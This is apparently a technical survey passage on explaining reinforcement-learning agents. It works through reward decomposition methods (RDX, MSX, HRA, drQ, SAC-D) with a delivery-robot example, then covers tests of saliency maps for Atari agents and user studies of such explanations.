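A reward difference explanation, or RDX, compares two actions type by type:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive Δ_c is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. For Recharge, the RDX is +2 for delivery, +4 for stranding and −1 for charging, which add up to its total advantage of 5 over Deliver.

An RDX with many types can be too long to take in, so Erwig and colleagues also defined a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the fruit example, four types favor moving up over moving right, by a total of 0.20. The three largest advantages of moving right add up to 0.22, so those three fruits are enough to explain the choice. In the comparison with moving left, one fruit's advantage of 0.14 outweighs disadvantages of about 0.12. When Erwig and colleagues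 compared all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one type was enough in the vast majority of cases.

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this set MSX+ and add a second set, MSX−. If d is the total size of the disadvantages, then

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over all types with Δ_c < 0

MSX+ = the smallest set M of types for which Σ Δ_c > d, summing over M

If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is chosen by the tie-breaking rule, so a program can simply add advantages from the largest down until they exceed d. MSX− shows why a shorter list of advantages would not do. Let v be what remains of MSX+ without its smallest member:

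v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, both over MSX+

MSX− = the smallest set M of types for which Σ (−Δ_c) > v, summing over M

For the robot, d is 1. Delivery and stranding each exceed d on their own, and stranding is larger, so MSX+ contains only stranding. Removing stranding leaves MSX+ empty, so v is 0. Charging exceeds this, so MSX− contains only charging. The robot recharges because this avoids an average loss of 4 points from stranding, which outweighs the 1 point it loses by charging.

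If the penalty for recharging were 5 points instead of 1, the robot would still recharge, but neither advantage would be enough alone. MSX+ would then contain both delivery and stranding, which sum to 6 points. Without delivery, 4 points would be left, less than the 5-point penalty.

(The definitions have a small gap. Juozapaitis and colleagues state that both sets are empty when an action has no disadvantages. But d is then 0, and an empty set has a sum of 0, which isn't greater than d. Taken literally, the formula for MSX+ requires one advantage.)

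### Why these explanations are shorter than an MSE

For the same decision, Khan and colleagues' MSE needed two statements and still left out the risk of stranding. The MSX starts from the difference between the actions, so it selects the reward type that favours Recharge most.

According to Erwig and colleagues, an MSE is often longer partly because it has to show that the chosen action beats every alternative, and the alternatives may be worse for unrelated reasons. An MSX covers only one alternative, so each explanation is short, but a full account of one course recommendation might take 20 of them.

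Juozapaitis and colleagues object to the MSE's worst-case assumption about unstated terms. For the robot, this assumption gave a starting value of −63, which no run can produce and which matches nothing in the robot's own estimates. They argue that an agent's preference comes from the losses it predicts, so an explanation should use those predictions.

This is a fair account of the agent's preference, but an MSX proves less than an MSE. It shows only that the agent's estimates favour one action over another, and those estimates may be wrong.

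This can be an advantage when an engineer is looking for mistakes. Suppose the robot never got stranded in training, so its components for Deliver with a low battery are 10, 0 and 0. It would deliver, because 10 is more than 9. This action has no MSE because it isn't optimal, but it does have component Q-values, and the zero for stranding shows the engineer what the robot failed to learn.

An RDX can hide a danger that two actions share. With a high battery and a blocked corridor, Deliver differs from Recharge only by the 1 point for charging, so the RDX for stranding is zero. But the robot has a one-in-ten chance of getting stranded whichever action it chooses. This risk appears only in the component Q-values for stranding, which are −2 for both actions.

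### Gold that the agent never collects

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three learning rules on Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and two treasures. A cliff takes away 10 points, gold adds 10, and the treasures add 1 and 15. The paper gives the monster's penalty as −2 in a caption and −20 in the text. A run ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best route goes around the cliffs to the larger treasure.

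The grid is small enough to calculate the true components of any policy. The components from drQ and decomposed SARSA ended up almost exactly right, and both agents learned the best route. HRA's components stayed far from the true values of its own policy, and the agent failed.

The components also showed why. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right, into a wall, until the run ended. Its treasure component was about the same for every action, but its gold component was higher for the three actions that didn't end the run. After bumping into the wall, the agent could still fetch gold or take the treasure. HRA added the two values together, although no route collects both in the way the sum implies. At the next step the agent faced the same choice with the same values, so it never collected either. The monster plays no part in this mistake, so the inconsistent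 penalty doesn't affect it.

This is good evidence against HRA, but weaker evidence for the neural version of drQ. The Cliffworld networks had no hidden layers, and their input marked only the agent's cell. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that such a network is equivalent to a table, which is the case the theorem already covers. The experiment also gives little support to the objection to SARSA, because SARSA's components were practically the same as drQ's.

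Some later researchers have used HRA for explanations anyway. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that HRA learned about as well as an agent with an undivided reward in a highway-driving environment. But Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that HRA's components can be wrong even when the agent performs well, so good performance doesn't show that its explanations are right.

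### What the parts revealed about a lunar lander

The other case study used Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. A safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and using fuel loses a little. To guide learning, the game's designers also added shaping rewards, which depend on the craft's angle, speed and distance from the landing pad, and on whether its legs touch the ground. Juozapaitis and colleagues split all these rewards into eight types.

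The drQ and SARSA agents learned to land consistently. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared firing the main engine with doing nothing when the lander was near the landing pad. The MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although one would expect the risk of a crash to dominate the decision there. They found the same pattern at other points in the flight. This matters to a designer who cares about safe landings, because the agent might choose differently if the shaping rewards ever conflicted with the real goal.

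The HRA agent crashed by toppling over or flying off the screen. Its RDX showed that it favoured doing nothing because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. A quick crash ended the run and stopped those penalties from adding up.

The components also exposed a training fault. HRA had learned huge positive values for some reward types that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. Its step sizes could produce small positive values early in training, and these grew after entering the targets for later updates. An engineer could easily miss this fault in a single Q-value, because a positive total is not unusual.

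In these cases, experts found faults in agents they had built themselves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested the explanations on people without that expertise.

### Large parts with little influence

MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI and the University of Texas extended the method to agents that have a separate network for the policy. They gave the critic, the network that estimates Q-values, one output for each type of reward, and trained the policy on the sum of these outputs. They applied this to a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic and named their version SAC-D.

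Soft actor-critic has two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. When MacGlashan and colleagues took the lower estimate separately for each type of reward, the agent did markedly worse than the original. As with HRA, components from different sources don't add up to a sensible total. The agent did better when they took all the components from the critic with the lower total. When they also made a change to reduce conflicts between the components during training, it slightly outperformed the original on average over eight tasks. Splitting the reward therefore need not make an agent worse, but it can take extra work.

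MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that a large component may have little influence on the agent's choice if it is nearly the same for every action. They measure a component's influence by removing it from the sum and calculating how much the preferred action changes.

We can apply this test to the robot by removing one type at a time and keeping its later decisions the same:

| Type removed | Recharge | Deliver | Action chosen |
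|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | −1 | −4 | Recharge |
| Stranding | 9 | 8 | Recharge |
| Charging | 10 | 4 | Recharge |

Removing any single reward type would not change the decision, even though stranding is identified as the critical advantage in the MSX. The advantage in delivery is 2 points, which would outweigh the disadvantage in charging even if stranding carried no penalty. An MSX therefore gives a sufficient reason for the choice, but the agent might have chosen the same action without that reason. MSX− doesn't test for this, because it is computed using only the advantages in MSX+ and leaves out others that could take their place.

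If recharging took away 5 points, removing either delivery or stranding from the reward would make the robot deliver. An engineer who wants to know which rewards are decisive should therefore calculate the MSX and also run the removal test.

### Someone has to choose the types

A designer can divide a reward in many ways, and the choice affects an MSX as it does an MSE. If the robot's designer had merged delivery and stranding into one type called "outcome", the RDX would be +6 for the outcome and −1 for charging, and the risk of stranding would no longer appear.

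Dividing a reward type too finely can also hide it from the explanation. If the designer splits the stranding penalty of −20 into four penalties of −5, for recovery, repairs, delay and a dissatisfied customer, each one favours Recharge by only 1 point. Delivery, with 2 points, becomes the largest advantage. It outweighs the charging cost by itself, so MSX+ contains only delivery.

In *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, Grimm and Singh (2019) had a program learn how to divide the reward instead. They note that many divisions are valid but uninteresting, such as giving every part an equal share of each reward. Their method favours parts that an agent can collect separately, so that a policy that pursues one part collects little of the others. It also penalises empty parts.

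Grimm and Singh tried the method on a grid of 25 squares with a reward in each corner. With four parts, the program could assign one corner to each, and with two, it divided the grid into halves. Training didn't always work, and some early runs put all four rewards into one part. They reduced this problem by giving more weight to the parts closest to becoming empty. The method also has to return the environment to particular states and try different policies from there, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere.

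When the division is learned, nobody has to choose the reward types, but parts that an agent can collect separately may still mean nothing to a person. In the grid, a reader can see that a part corresponds to a corner, but in a more complicated task someone would have to work out what each part stands for.

The learning rule matters here too. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA with RD², which also trains a separate value for each source of reward. Like drQ, RD² computes every target using the action with the largest total value, so its components can describe a single policy.

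### Linking each part to the state

An RDX shows that the robot avoids a stranding risk, but not that the risk comes from its low battery. One way to add this information is to show where in the image each type of reward favours acting. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) does this for a robot that chooses a point in a camera image. It trains one network for each reward type. Each network gives every pixel a Q-value, and the robot selects the pixel whose Q-values have the largest sum.

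In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) look for the parts of the state that produce each type of reward. They first drew saliency maps for the components of an agent playing Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots. The agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. The map for the hole-filling component highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because of the reward and doesn't cause it.

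Their method learns a mask for each type, which keeps some features of the state and hides the rest. Training has three main aims:

- The features that a mask keeps should be sufficient to predict the reward or to choose an action.
- Each mask should keep as little as possible.
- Masks for different types should share little information.

They also alter details that should be irrelevant, such as the score display, and train the network to produce the same features despite these changes. One version, R-Mask, learns masks that predict the immediate rewards. The other, Q-Mask, makes the agent learn each component Q-value from the masked state.

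In Gopher, R-Mask picked out the farmer and the gopher, while a similar network without the extra aims focused on irrelevant things such as a passing bird. Lu and colleagues also checked how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked state as from the full one. It did so about 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, so in about a third of the Ms. Pac-Man decisions, the masks had removed something that affected the choice. Without the aims of keeping little and sharing little, the actions matched 88% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, so those aims made the masks neater there but considerably less likely to preserve the agent's choice.

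The aims can conflict in the delivery robot example. A low battery both reduces the chance of delivery and increases the risk of stranding, so accurate masks for these two types must both keep the battery, which conflicts with the aim of sharing little information. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with rewards that have common causes.

Another problem with R-Mask is that it could leave out the robot's battery, because while the robot is working, its immediate rewards depend only on whether it recharges. Q-Mask would need to keep the battery, because the component Q-values include later rewards. In a small test task where Lu and colleagues knew the right answer, Q-Mask matched it better than R-Mask, but its masks were less clear in the Atari games.

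### Splitting the value of a finished agent

The methods so far require the designer to define the types before training starts, as Milani and colleagues point out. Many existing agents have only a single Q-value, and nobody can recover the parts from that number alone. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves the closely related result that a finished Q-function doesn't determine which future states the agent expects. Its method therefore records that information during training, without changing what the agent learns.

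The limit is less strict if the reward code and a simulator are available. A component Q-value depends only on the policy and the environment, so a program can run the finished policy many times and add up the rewards of each type. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a language model to identify the meaningful parts of the reward and rewrite the reward code to return them separately. A second model checks the result, and a third suggests corrections if needed. The program then simulates what happens after an action and reports the reward of each type. It can also show when each reward arrives, a division that *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) develops in detail.

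Kim and colleagues tried the system on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. The system matched users' questions to the right explanation tool in 96.7% of cases. This tests how well it interprets questions, not whether its division of the reward helps anyone understand the agent.

When the environment is uncertain, the simulation method matters. Kim and colleagues based their method on earlier work that follows the most probable future. If the delivery robot sets out with a low battery, it will most probably succeed and earn 10 points. Recharging first earns 9, so the simulation would make recharging, the correct decision, look like a mistake. The program has to average over many simulated runs to include the one-in-five chance that the robot gets stranded.

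Even with enough runs, simulation shows the rewards the policy will actually receive, which may differ from those the agent expected. For example, the robot that never got stranded in training delivers with a low battery. Simulation would give the correct components for Deliver, 8, −4 and 0, showing an engineer that the action is poor. The robot's own components, 10, 0 and 0, would show why it chose that action, but they exist only if it learned them during training. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for radio systems, still presents drQ, which trains the agent on separate rewards from the start, as a leading example of reward decomposition.

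## From 2019: testing whether saliency maps show the real reasons

In a small problem, researchers can compare a split Q-value with the true components, as Juozapaitis and colleagues did in Cliffworld. A saliency map of an Atari agent has no known right answer. Researchers had mostly judged maps by whether they looked sensible, which depends on the viewer's ideas about the game as well as on the network. In 2019 they began to run experiments to test both the maps and the explanations people drew from them.

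### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps for agents. Eleven of these papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. They made 46 claims, all of which assumed that the shaded areas were what the agent was focusing on. Forty also offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

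One group suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route and tested this by placing an extra pellet beside it. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its moves from training. The same group turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Another group thought that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for air, so they ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

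Many of the other claims were too vague to test. According to one, an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. According to another, a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly overtaken enough cars. It's hard to think of an observation that would prove either claim wrong. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a standard form:

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B

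Here X is a set of objects in the game, R is something the network has learned to represent, and B is something the agent does. In Breakout, for example, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to send the ball there.

The map is evidence only for the part about X. People infer R from the map and the behaviour, and several answers usually fit. Suppose the delivery robot sees its battery level as a gauge in a picture, and a map of the gap between its two Q-values highlights the gauge. The network may have learned to read the gauge or, if the gauge turns red when the battery is low, only to respond to red. Filling the battery wouldn't show which, because the robot would deliver in either case. An experimenter would have to separate the battery level from the colour, for instance by redesigning the gauge so that a low battery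 appears in blue.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Saliency methods that blur or cover part of a picture change its pixels but not the state of the game, and they produce pictures the game could never have drawn. To test a claim about bricks or enemies, Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks or enemies and had the game draw a new picture. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose details an experimenter can set directly.

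The change also has to leave the relevant concept intact, as when moving a wall of bricks sideways preserves the tunnel in it. Moving the player may also alter its distance from everything else, so an experimenter couldn't tell which change made the difference.

They used A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, to train agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. For every changed game they drew three saliency maps, one each by using gradients, blurring and removing objects.

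Atrey and colleagues first tested the Breakout tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should stay about equally salient when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became less salient when they moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the saliency pattern. Reflecting the bricks, or the whole scene, also changed the saliency map. They concluded that the tunnel's salience depends heavily on its location, so the popular explanation doesn't hold for all tunnels.

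This is good evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels, but it doesn't rule out that the agent aims at a tunnel in the place where it usually digs one. The experiment measured how salient the tunnel was, not where the agent sent the ball, so it didn't directly test the part of the claim about behaviour.

In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's own figure. This might mean that the agent had learned to associate a rising score with reward. Amidar is also completely predictable, so the agent might have memorised which move to make at each score. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 runs of each for 1,000 steps:

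- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changes reduced the agent's reward, but by different amounts. The reward usually fell because the agent died early. The salience of the score stayed close to its normal pattern under all four changes. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience was between 0.04 and 0.27. So the map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score display, but its intensity gave almost no indication of how much each change would harm the agent's play.

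The last case concerned Amidar's five enemies. After watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues thought that enemies close to the player were more salient, which would suggest that the agent had learned to look out for them. They measured distance and salience over 1,000 frames, and in the object maps the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, so there was no consistent relationship. They then moved enemies closer or farther away, and the correlations were practically zero.

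They report the same negative result for the other maps, but their figures for the blurring maps are less clear. In ordinary play, all five correlations were negative, between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearby enemies tended to be slightly more salient. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so distance itself probably didn't cause the weak pattern in ordinary play.

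Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that when a hypothesis fails under this method, the map may have misrepresented the network, or the person may have misread an accurate map. Each hypothesis also takes a lot of human work. They wanted tests that evaluate only the maps and that a computer could run on thousands of frames.

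### Randomising the network

One such test already existed for image classifiers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on this learning should change. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. (The second test has no direct counterpart for agents, which learn without labels.)

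Plain gradient maps passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative values on the way back through the network and produces cleaner pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network.

Maps from some other methods still showed a recognizable bird after several of the network's layers had been randomized. These methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the input image stays visible regardless of what the network has learned. The positive and negative values in the maps had changed completely, but a viewer could easily have mistaken the maps for valid explanations.

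Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of the failures might come from the test pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a random network may respond to it too, and its map will then resemble the trained network's even if the method works. They joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random ones. Guided backpropagation therefore passes the test on some tasks, but Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test may be too easy to show which methods are good.

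Their objection may well apply to Atari, because a typical frame has a few bright objects on a black background, and even an untrained network might respond mostly to those.

Huber and colleagues applied the weight test to five methods that alter the picture, using DQN agents for four games and 1,000 frames from each. Two of the methods were the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action. The other three came from image classification:

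- Occlusion covers one small square at a time and measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value.
- RISE covers many random combinations of areas and gives each pixel the average output when it was visible.
- LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the visible patches.

Most of the maps changed as they should. The main exception was the blurring method, whose maps changed little when the output layer became random, although this layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Covering areas in black instead of blurring them didn't help. But when Huber and colleagues measured the change in only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

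This supports the objection Puri and colleagues had made with their chess example. It also weakens the best-known explanations of Atari agents, many of which came from the original blurring method.

### Which maps are most faithful?

A map can pass the weight test and still highlight the wrong things. To measure faithfulness, Huber and colleagues hid the whole frame, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the picture), starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output should rise quickly. They plotted the output at each step and used the area under the curve as the score.

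They measured the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. They hid pixels with either black or random noise. The table gives the best method for each combination, with the score of a completely random map in brackets.

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
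| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Random map 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | Random map 0.89 |

No method scored best in every test, and in two cases a random map scored slightly higher than all of them. Results also varied a lot from frame to frame. With black, SARFA was best at identifying what mattered for the choice of action in three of the four games, while occlusion and LIME were better for the Q-value. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. The game score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

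The delivery robot shows how the ranking can depend on the output. Its battery is low, the corridor is clear, and it recharges. Suppose that a hidden battery counts as high and a hidden corridor as blocked. We can then uncover the two variables in either order:

| Uncovered first | Q(Recharge) at each step | Advantage of Recharge at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 6, 6, 9 | −0.5, 5.5, 2.5 |
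| Corridor | 6, 9, 9 | −0.5, −0.5, 2.5 |

A map that ranks the corridor first scores better for the Q-value, and a map that ranks the battery first scores better for the advantage. Both results are correct, because the corridor determines how much recharging is worth and the battery determines whether the robot recharges. If a hidden battery counted as low and a hidden corridor as clear, uncovering them would change nothing, and every map would get the same score.

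The Atari results also depended on how the pixels were hidden. Occlusion with black squares scored well when the test also used black. When Huber and colleagues switched to grey squares in Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion's Q-value score rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the noise test but fell from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black test, lower than a random map's. SARFA's scores changed in a similar way when it used blurring, which is meant to avoid this dependence on a particular colour.

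Huber and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide exactly what they want to know before choosing a method. In Ms. Pac-Man, covering something in black effectively deletes it, so SARFA with black can show which objects' presence affected the choice of action. They also warn against the common practice of adjusting a method until its maps look reasonable.

The measures of faithfulness used for classifiers also give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that two of them can give higher scores to opposite explanations of the same output. A researcher who reports that a map is "faithful" therefore needs to name the measure used.

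### Pictures the agent has never met

Blurred and half-hidden frames have the same problem as the impossible states in some Shapley calculations, because nothing in training determines what a network should output for them. Some of Huber and colleagues' agents gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the unaltered frame.

This can make maps misleading even when the calculation is correct. For example, two delivery robots might see their battery gauge in a picture and have identical Q-values in all eight working states, so they depend on the battery in the same way whenever they are working. Neither has ever seen a blurred gauge. The first robot's network happens to give the same outputs for a blurred gauge as for a low battery, while the second robot's network gives the same outputs as for a high battery. When we blur the low gauge, the first robot's outputs don't change, so its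 map leaves the battery blank. The second robot would now deliver, so its map highlights the battery.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires faithful scores to predict what happens when someone alters the input, and requires the model's training to have prepared it for such alterations. An engineer could meet the second requirement by including blurred frames in an agent's training, but this would produce a different agent from the one that needed explaining.

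Another approach is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and train a new network on what remains. If the pixels mattered, the new network should do worse. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical images, notes that when Hooker and colleagues tried this on classifiers, several methods did little better than random rankings. Retraining an agent has the same drawback as before. The new agent may learn a different strategy, so its score wouldn't show what the old agent relied on.

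Changing the game avoids images that the game could never produce, but the new situation can still be unfamiliar to the agent. An agent that always digs its tunnel on one side of the Breakout wall may never have seen a tunnel on the other side. The changed saliency map in Atrey and colleagues' experiment might therefore show how the agent responds to something new, rather than what it does in an ordinary game.

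### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for finding hypotheses to test by other means. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used them this way when a map that didn't highlight the flippers led them to check how their pinball agent played.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues developed this approach further in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the relevance of each object's pixels and average the total over a fixed set of frames. They repeat this during training to get a curve for each object. Because the frames stay the same, any change in a curve must come from the network, so a changing curve shows that the saliency method is not merely outlining shapes.

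In Breakout, they compared ten agents trained with each of four algorithms. All the agents first shifted their attention from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle, before their play noticeably improved. Later, the share of attention on the bricks rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and a related algorithm, but stayed near 20% in those trained with A2C and another policy-based algorithm. This suggested that the agents that attended more to the bricks would be more sensitive to their appearance.

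When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, these agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the other two kinds played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of them. The differences in attention to the bricks also appeared with three other saliency methods.

In another experiment, they added a second ball to Pong that brought no reward. The agents still gave it some attention. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it mostly went for the ball it gave more attention, but sometimes chose the unrewarded ball. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change these preferences.

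These are much stronger tests than looking at a map, because the agents could have behaved differently from what the curves suggested. They also suggest that Atrey and colleagues' tunnel result may not apply to every agent, since it came only from A2C agents, which give bricks relatively little attention.

However, the curves describe an agent's general habits and don't explain why it moved the paddle left in a particular frame. For A2C, Beylier and colleagues measured relevance in a layer that serves both the policy and the value estimate, so the curves can't separate the two. Someone also has to label the objects in advance, and the labels may leave out things that matter, such as distance or speed.

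### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

An explanation of a decision usually implies what the agent would do in a slightly different situation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, use these implications to score explanations written by language models. They trained three agents with different rewards in Crafter, a game about gathering resources and surviving. One looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. Two of these agents can make the same move in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain a move.

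For each explanation, a language model writes five predictions. Each prediction pairs a change to the state with the action the agent should then take if the explanation is right. A program makes the change, runs the agent and checks whether it takes the predicted action. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Kim and colleagues also built a system that checks its explanations before giving them to the user. It drafts an explanation using several tools, including Shapley values, and splits the draft into claims. It then tests doubtful claims by editing the state and removes those that fail. In 41 test cases, it scored 0.46 on average, compared with 0.20 for the best existing method. Without the tests it scored 0.17, and asking the language model to reconsider its draft raised this only to 0.18. A language model rated all the versions almost equally fluent, so a reader couldn't have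 picked out the better explanations by their style.

The new system has some advantage because it checks its claims by editing states, which is also how the benchmark scores them. The predictions also differ between explanations, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test. The benchmark covers written explanations, but a researcher could test a claim drawn from a saliency map the same way.

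### What a reader may infer from one map

Suppose a single saliency map, made by blurring parts of the delivery robot's picture, highlights the battery gauge. We can infer that blurring the gauge changed a particular output of the network in this frame. We can conclude that the gauge affected the robot's preference for recharging only if that output compares the two actions, as the gap between their Q-values does.

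We can't infer that the network understands the gauge as a battery level, or that it would respond the same way if the corridor were blocked. The blank parts of the picture don't prove much either, because a map made by changing one thing at a time can be blank when only a combination matters, as with the battery and the corridor at the robot's second step.

To find out whether the robot recharges because its battery is low, we have to fill the battery in the simulator, let the simulator redraw the picture, and see whether the robot delivers instead. If it does, it was recharging because the battery was low.

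## From 2019: do these explanations help people understand an agent?

An explanation can describe a decision accurately and still give a reader the wrong idea of the agent. Researchers can find this out only by testing readers. Only 16 of the 74 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey on explaining reinforcement learning included user studies, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). Khan and colleagues had mainly asked students what they thought of the explanations, but from 2019 several teams tested what people had learned about the agent.

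### Saliency maps and reward bars in a tank game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which show the component Q-values for each action in a bar chart. Their 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None was studying computer science or had taken a course in AI, though 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

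Commercial strategy games allow too many actions for a controlled study, so the team built its own game. The agent controls a tank on a map divided into quarters, and at each decision it must attack one quarter. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

The agent had six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, so one decision could have 24 bars. Each bar had five saliency maps, one for each kind of change that a program made to a property of a whole object, such as turning an enemy into a friend or a big fort into a small one. The maps showed how much each change affected the component Q-value.

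All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the game, predicted which object the agent would attack, and then saw what it did. At this point, one group also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and the control group saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25% for each of four basic ideas in the description, added a little for subtler points, and deducted a little for errors.

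The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = .005). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05. People who saw reward bars did better than people who didn't (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .0858).

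The last two comparisons both include the group that saw both explanations, once among the people who saw bars and once among those who saw maps. Part of the apparent effect of the bars may therefore come from seeing bars and maps together. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to do significantly better than the control group.

The descriptions also differed in what they mentioned:

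| Point in the description | People who mentioned it | How many of them had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 saw bars |
| It takes future points into account | 13 | 9 saw bars |
| It expects penalties that it shouldn't expect | 8 | 8 saw bars |
| It behaves differently when it is close to death | 15 | 10 saw maps |

About half of the participants saw each kind of explanation, so 36 out of 46 is well above chance, but 10 out of 15 is only slightly above it.

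The unnecessary penalties were a fault in the agent's estimates. The agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other choice, but its components for harming allies were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies. It had learned by decomposed SARSA, so its values included the random attacks on allies it made in training. This effect was negligible in Cliffworld, but here it was large enough that eight people without any training in AI noticed it. Most of the people who saw the bars didn't mention it.

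### Why the predictions did not improve

The predictions showed no such benefit. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the 14 decisions.

For some decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted the agent's action correctly, which left little room for an explanation to help. For others, the agent did something that people found strange, and no group did better than guessing. In one case it attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and everyone who had seen only reward bars got it wrong. In another, it attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally. Only 19 people predicted this, and about two thirds of them had seen reward bars.

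The test was hard because participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision. They had to work out a general rule from explanations of earlier decisions, and local explanations don't provide such a rule.

The delivery robot shows how this can go wrong. Suppose we see the reward bars for a low battery and a clear corridor, and conclude that the robot recharges to avoid getting stranded. The next robot has a high battery and a blocked corridor, with a one-in-ten chance of stranding. We might well predict that it will recharge, but it delivers, because recharging a battery that is already high wouldn't reduce the risk. The bars and our conclusion were both right about the first decision, but the bars didn't show when recharging helps.

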